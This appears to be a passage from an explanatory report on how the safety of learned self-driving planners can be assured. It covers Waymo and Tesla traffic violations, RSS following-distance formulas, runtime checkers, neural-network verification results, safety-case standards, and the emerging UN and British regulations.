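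Tesla's defence, as in the poor-visibility crashes, is that the driver can take over. This works better when a car wrongly sets off from a red light than when it fails to stop for one. If a stationary car sets off at 2 metres per second squared, a driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds stops it within about 3 metres. But suppose a car approaching at 64 km/h normally brakes at 3 metres per second squared, starting 53 metres before the line. The driver needs about 50 metres to stop on a dry road, including the reaction time. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake as usual therefore has only 3 metres, or about a sixth of a second, to notice that it hasn't, and can get a larger margin only by braking before knowing that anything is wrong.

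### What Waymo and Tesla disclose about their planners

Both companies have described their designs only in outline, so we don't know which decisions their networks make. This makes these cases weaker evidence about learned decision-making.

Waymo's learned networks generate the car's trajectories and a separate layer checks them, but the company hasn't published how much of the final choice depends on hand-written priorities. The school-bus recall suggests that some of it does, since a "feature" for not blocking buses sounds like something engineers added deliberately. Waymo also began installing the correction only six days after deciding to release it, which would be easy with a written rule. But engineers can also train a network to avoid blocking buses, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

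Tesla goes further towards a purely learned planner, by its own account. Its release notes for FSD version 12, from 2024, describe a single end-to-end network for city streets that was trained on millions of video clips and replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. The violations under investigation happened after that change, so a learned part probably made many of the bad decisions. However, the notes don't rule out hand-written checks on the network's output. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has said that the network can produce intermediate descriptions of the scene, which engineers can use to investigate errors. Tesla could therefore know much more about the cause of a red-light violation than its customers do.

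### Finding the part that failed

Companies can look for an error's cause by replaying the recorded scene with one part changed. If a car entered a closed lane, engineers could first correct the list of objects and run the same planner again. If the simulated car stays out, the error came from the perception software. If it still enters, they could change the planner's priorities, then the map. Look's experiment with UniAD used the same idea, keeping the perception software and replacing the planner.

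The school-bus fault shows why a wrong decision may not have a single cause. Waymo's cars had the feature for priority vehicles before August 2025 without showing the fault, which appeared only when the new prediction method was combined with that feature. Changing the priorities removed the fault, and going back to the old predictions would have done so too. An engineer could accurately describe it as an error in the predictor, which may have been learned, or in a planning rule. The more useful conclusion is that Waymo's tests before the release didn't catch how the two would interact.

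Outsiders can't run these tests without the recordings and the software, so they depend on what companies tell regulators. Waymo left the "description of the cause" blank in the school-bus report and in 26E035, as it had for the flood recall. It explained the school-bus failure under a different heading, but in the construction-zone report it joined possible explanations with "and/or" without specifying which applied. In the Austin case, the NTSB's investigation made the remote agent's wrong answer public.

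Crash statistics are also a poor measure of wrong decisions. Waymo's school-bus and closed-lane violations barely affect its low rate of injury crashes, because hardly any of them ended in a collision. A crash can also happen without a clear decision error. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company said that the child had "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind an SUV, according to School Bus Fleet. If that account is right, the car may have done nothing wrong, although a careful driver might already have slowed down beside parked cars near a school.

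## What it would take to show a learned driving system safe

Developers can learn little about wrong decisions from crash rates, so they need other evidence that a planner is safe. They have good methods for testing detectors, but most of these don't work for planners.

### Why a planner is harder to test than a detector

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, made much of this argument while working at Mobileye, which sells driver assistance systems. Set out in full, it runs:

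1. A detector's output has a right answer. People can label the pedestrians in a recording, and a program can count how many the detector found.
2. The detector's output doesn't change the recording, so engineers can test every new version on the same scenes.
3. A planner's output often has no single right answer. When a woman steps into the road, braking and steering round her may both be safe, so a planner that differs from the human driver hasn't necessarily made a mistake.
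4. A planner's decisions change what the car meets next. If the car edges forward at a junction, another driver may brake, and a recording in which the car waited can't show that.
5. Engineers therefore have to test a planner on the road or in a simulator.
6. On the road, fatal crashes are so rare that a convincing test takes hundreds of millions of miles, and a change to the software may mean starting again.
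7. In a simulator, miles are cheap, but someone has to show that the simulated road users behave like real ones.
8. Developers are therefore further from showing that a planner is safe than from showing that a detector is.

A simulator that is accurate for one version of a planner may not be accurate for the next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. Suppose engineers show that a planner crashes equally often in the simulator and on the road, and then change the planner. Once in 100 million hours, the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a fatal crash. The simulated drivers were never tested against this behaviour and may not react to it realistically, so the simulator can fail to reveal a death rate ten times the target.

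Waymo's driving software, its simulator and the "Critic" that grades the driving could share the same errors, because Waymo's 2025 account describes one foundation model behind all three. If that model is wrong about how people react to a car that stops in a fast lane, the planner could learn unsafe behavior, the simulator could make it look harmless and the Critic could grade it as acceptable. The Critic also reviews real driving, which offers some protection. Waymo acknowledges in its 2026 account that simulation can hide situations that a driverless car would reveal.

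### Detectors are hard to test too

The argument overstates the case for detectors. ACDC showed that even in labelled scenes, the labels can omit pedestrians too faint to make out, and thick fog is as rare in recordings as on the road.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough to validate sensing, because a car can have two independent subsystems that each detect every object. If each fails dangerously once in 32,000 hours, and the failures are unrelated, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But fog can make both fail together, as in the earlier example of a camera and a lidar. If all failures happen in the foggiest 1% of hours but are otherwise unrelated, they coincide about once in 10 million hours.

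There is not enough evidence to show that either detectors or planners are safe in thick fog. The difference in evidence between the two is greatest in ordinary weather, where labelled recordings are plentiful.

### Planning by rules that a computer can check

There is also a good case for the opposite conclusion, that planning is easier to assure than perception. Nobody can define exactly what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers can test a detector only on more examples. A planned movement is a list of positions and speeds, so a program can use physics to check whether the plan leaves enough room to stop. The check is the same whether the plan came from hand-written rules or a large neural network.

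Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), on this idea. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car with traffic on all sides can't escape a driver who swerves into it.

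For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

gap = vᵣt + ½at² + (vᵣ + at)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

where vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the least it will then brake, and B is the most the front car might brake. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

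Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10 + 0.25, or 10.25 metres, before it brakes and 21² / 8, or 55.1 metres, while braking. The front car covers 20² / 16, or 25 metres. The gap has to be 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

The table shows how the gap grows as the rear car's braking gets weaker. The last column assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly this gap.

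| Road | Rear car's minimum braking | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 4 m/s² | 40 m | 1,590 |
| Wet | 3 m/s² | 59 m | 1,130 |
| Icy | 1 m/s² | 206 m | 340 |

The front car can still brake at 8 in every row. This is cautious, but it covers the case where the front car is on a cleared patch of road and the rear car is on ice.

The proof that this works starts from the fact that the rear car can't hit the front car while the gap is safe. When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake at b or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula provides just enough room for this, so no crash can happen before the gap is safe again. The same reasoning applies each time the gap shrinks. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of the car-following rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, and a way to turn the model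 into code for which the proof still holds. There is no comparable proof that any detector will find every pedestrian.

### Where the proof stops

The proof holds only if its inputs are right. Suppose the software's only error is to overestimate friction on a wet road. It assumes the car can brake at 4 m/s² and keeps a 40-metre gap, but the car manages only 3 m/s². If the car in front brakes as hard as it can, the rear car hits it at up to 38 km/h.

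Perception errors are worse. If the system doesn't detect a van in fog, the software can't calculate the gap to it, and driving straight into the van passes the check.

Using the worst case for every input would avoid some of these errors but make the car useless in traffic. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated gaps ranging from 1.4 to 727 metres for two cars at 25 metres per second with different braking abilities. A car that always kept 727 metres would hold up everyone behind it, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the values.

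Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel funded while it was developing RSS with Mobileye, also found cases that the original formula doesn't cover. Suppose a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared follows a lorry that can brake at only 4, both travelling at 20 metres per second, with the same response time and acceleration as before. The formula gives a safe gap of zero because the car can stop in a much shorter distance than the lorry. But the car gets closer to the lorry during its response time, and needs a gap of about 1.9 metres to avoid hitting it. The original proof is still valid because it assumed that the front car could brake harder, but an engineer who applied the formula to a car following a lorry could set too small a gap.

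One proposed remedy for uncertain conditions is to divide the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, such as flat dry road or possible ice on a hill, and prove a safe following distance for each. The car then has to work out which set it is in. After rain in near-freezing weather, it would assume there might be ice on a bridge before detecting any. This allows short following distances on dry roads, but the car's safety depends on choosing the right set, and that choice relies largely on perception.

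RSS also covers only the dangers that someone has written into it. A rule about following distance can't determine whether floodwater is too deep, and the San Antonio Waymo could have kept a safe distance from other traffic and still ended up in the creek. "Closed lane" and "an officer's instruction to wait" are no easier to define than "pedestrian".

The objection therefore holds for part of planning. Developers can assure distance-keeping better than they can assure any detector, if the car has accurate information about its surroundings and tire grip. They don't have this advantage for decisions that depend on interpreting a scene.

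### Checking each movement before the car makes it

A runtime checker, separate from the planner and simpler than it, applies rules like these while the car is driving. It tests each movement the planner proposes, and the car carries out only those that pass. If a movement fails, the car uses a fallback, usually braking. The idea is older than modern self-driving cars. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, cites papers on Simplex, a design for upgrading control systems safely while they run.

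This design is attractive because engineers have to verify only the checker and the fallback, not the planner. In the nuPlan tests, a checker of this kind cut Mosaic's at-fault collisions from 40 to 16.

The check has to come early enough for the fallback to work. On slippery ice, a car at 50 km/h needs about 100 metres to stop, so rejecting a movement 60 metres before an obstacle is too late. The checker should therefore reject any movement after which the car could no longer stop in time. The checker also needs its own information, because if it uses the same list of objects as the planner, it will miss a planned collision with a pedestrian who isn't on the list.

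Waymo's "validation layer" is the best-known example on public roads. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", which is a reason not to rely on the planner alone. According to Waymo's 2025 account, the layer can verify the learned model's trajectories because the model has an explicit list of objects and road features.

According to the 2026 account, the layer checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and is itself "AI-based", using techniques such as reinforcement learning. A learned checker may detect dangers that nobody could write a rule for, but it needs much of the same assurance as a learned planner. It may not be fully independent of the planner either, since the part of the model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them.

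Waymo published that description in August 2026, and its cars entered closed freeway lanes in October and November. Waymo hasn't explained whether the layer failed to recognise that the lanes were closed or didn't treat entering them as a reason to reject the trajectory.

### Proving things about a neural network

Engineers could avoid relying on a checker if they could prove that the network itself behaves correctly. With formal verification, they try to prove this for every input in a defined range, not just a sample. A typical property is that a network still recognises a stop sign as long as no pixel's brightness changes by more than a set amount.

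The usual method calculates limits on each value in the network, layer by layer. If a pixel's brightness x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then 3x − 1 lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Simple limits soon become too wide because they ignore how values are related. For example, they put x − x between −0.2 and 0.2, although it is always 0. Better tools track how values depend on the input, and split the range into smaller pieces when the limits are still too wide.

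Tools for verifying neural networks have become powerful. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The second-place tool settled 3,108, and its developers built it in two months, mainly with Anthropic's Claude.

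Most of the problems are much smaller than the ones a self-driving car presents. The object detection test uses images of 52 by 52 pixels and a cut-down version of YOLOv2. It checks only that at least one box still marks the same object after a small change to the image. Another test, from indoor robotics, covers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Training a network so that engineers can verify it also lowers its accuracy. The table shows results for small image classifiers. "Verified" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a tool proved that no permitted change to the image would alter the network's answer.

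| Image set | Permitted change per pixel, out of 255 | Accuracy | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Fog changes pixels far more than this. In the earlier example of a woman in a dark coat, fog raised the coat's brightness from 40 to 178. If every pixel could change independently by 138, the permitted images would include many with no woman in them, and no network could pass.

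A better approach is to describe the fog with a few numbers, as the haze equation does, and prove the property for a range of those numbers. Ladner and colleagues include a test of this type that slants the image of a handwritten digit by varying amounts, and six tools settled all 72 problems. Similar proofs may be possible for fog, but they would cover only fog that matches the equation, not drops on the lens.

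Verification works best on small networks that make decisions from a few numbers. One set of networks uses five inputs and 300 neurons to advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Three tools solved all 186 verification problems for these networks, each within about two minutes, whereas some took days when researchers first tried them. This supports the view that planning is easier to assure. But a modern planner receives the movements of dozens of road users, or raw video, and someone still has to write down what it should do.

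### Building a safety case

Since no single method is enough, developers combine them in a safety case. They start with a claim, such as "this car poses no unreasonable risk in rain in this city", break it into smaller claims, and give evidence for each. A good safety case also lists what could prove each claim wrong. Part of one for rain might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
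|---|---|---|
| The car detects people far enough away to stop | Detection distances in real rain, by day and night | Heavier rain than in any test |
| It can brake as hard as the planner assumes | Tests on wet roads with worn tyres | Standing water or ice |
| It detects when its view is too poor | Missed and false alarms on obscured recordings | A kind of obstruction that nobody has recorded |
| It can then stop somewhere safe | Track tests and past stops | A fast road with no shoulder |
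| The company learns of failures quickly | Fleet monitoring | Near misses that nobody logs |

Each new software release can invalidate earlier evidence of safety. The release behind Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, could have made a safety case that was sound in July 2025 wrong by September.

ISO 26262, an older standard among several that guide this work, deals with faults such as a broken wire or a software bug. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car without such faults can still crash because of a bad driving decision.

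ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as when low sun blinds a camera. According to Koopman and colleagues, who cite a 2017 draft, the standard divides situations into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. Developers search for unknown unsafe situations, then change the car or restrict where it drives. For Waymo, a flooded fast road evidently moved from unknown unsafe to known unsafe in April 2026.

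ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this thinking to machine learning. Under this specification, developers should set safety requirements for the learned part, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and keep monitoring the system in use. For a car that drives in fog, they would have to justify how much data from foggy conditions they used and how thick the fog was.

UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped write, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle, including its maintenance and its interactions with people. It lists many hazards and pitfalls to consider and calls for independent assessment. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum detection score, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same evidence is enough.

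Companies also set their own criteria. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) announced a paper on how the company decides whether its system is ready. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, presented the paper as a step towards transparency. Outsiders would also need the results for a given release to check the decision to deploy it.

### The UN regulation

The rules that the UN forum approved in June would make safety cases part of the law, but they aren't in force yet. The Secretary-General notified countries of the draft regulation, No. 185, on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The United States isn't a party to the agreement behind it. It is a party to the agreement behind a parallel set of rules, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, but each country has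 to write such rules into its own law.

Besides the tests and the safety case, the global version requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and to monitor cars in use, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that a co-chair of the drafting group explained at a March meeting that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. Regulators and industry held a first workshop on applying the rules in October, GlobalAutoRegs also reports.

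The regulation also requires an evaluation of the test methods, including simulation. That requirement addresses the weakest step in testing a planner, but approval authorities will need the expertise to judge a company's simulator.

The published summaries include no amount of rain, fog or ice that every car must handle. Under this approach, the manufacturer is largely responsible for specifying the weather its car can drive in and showing that the car is safe in those conditions. A car could therefore win approval without any evidence about how it drives in snow, as long as it reliably avoids driving in it.

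### The "careful and competent" driver

Similarly, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation, sets out ten draft principles for judging this. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

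Under the draft, any comparison with human drivers should use unimpaired, attentive people who follow the rules, in comparable places and circumstances. Waymo's published comparison wouldn't qualify because it uses the average driver, which is a lower standard. A comparison that ignored the weather might not qualify either, since the conditions might differ.

The British government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions, and decided against it. Trials in Britain will be too small to produce meaningful crash statistics for some time, and nobody could know whether a car had met the target before authorising it. Officials would instead assess how the car drives, including whether it anticipates hazards and travels at a suitable speed. Two government agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use.

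A driving test works for people partly because the examiner can assume, for example, that someone who stops properly for one school bus will probably stop for the next. A learned planner may pass the same test and fail after a software update or in unfamiliar light, so assessors would need to test it in many more scenes than a human test includes and repeat those tests for new releases.

Two of the principles apply directly to bad weather. The car should adapt to road and weather conditions and "maintain safe margins", and it should recognise its limits and have a plan for when it might exceed them. Neither principle gives a figure for visibility, speed or grip. Assessors could supply one by measuring how far away a car detects a pedestrian in dark clothing in a fog chamber, then checking that it always drives slowly enough to stop within that distance on a wet road.
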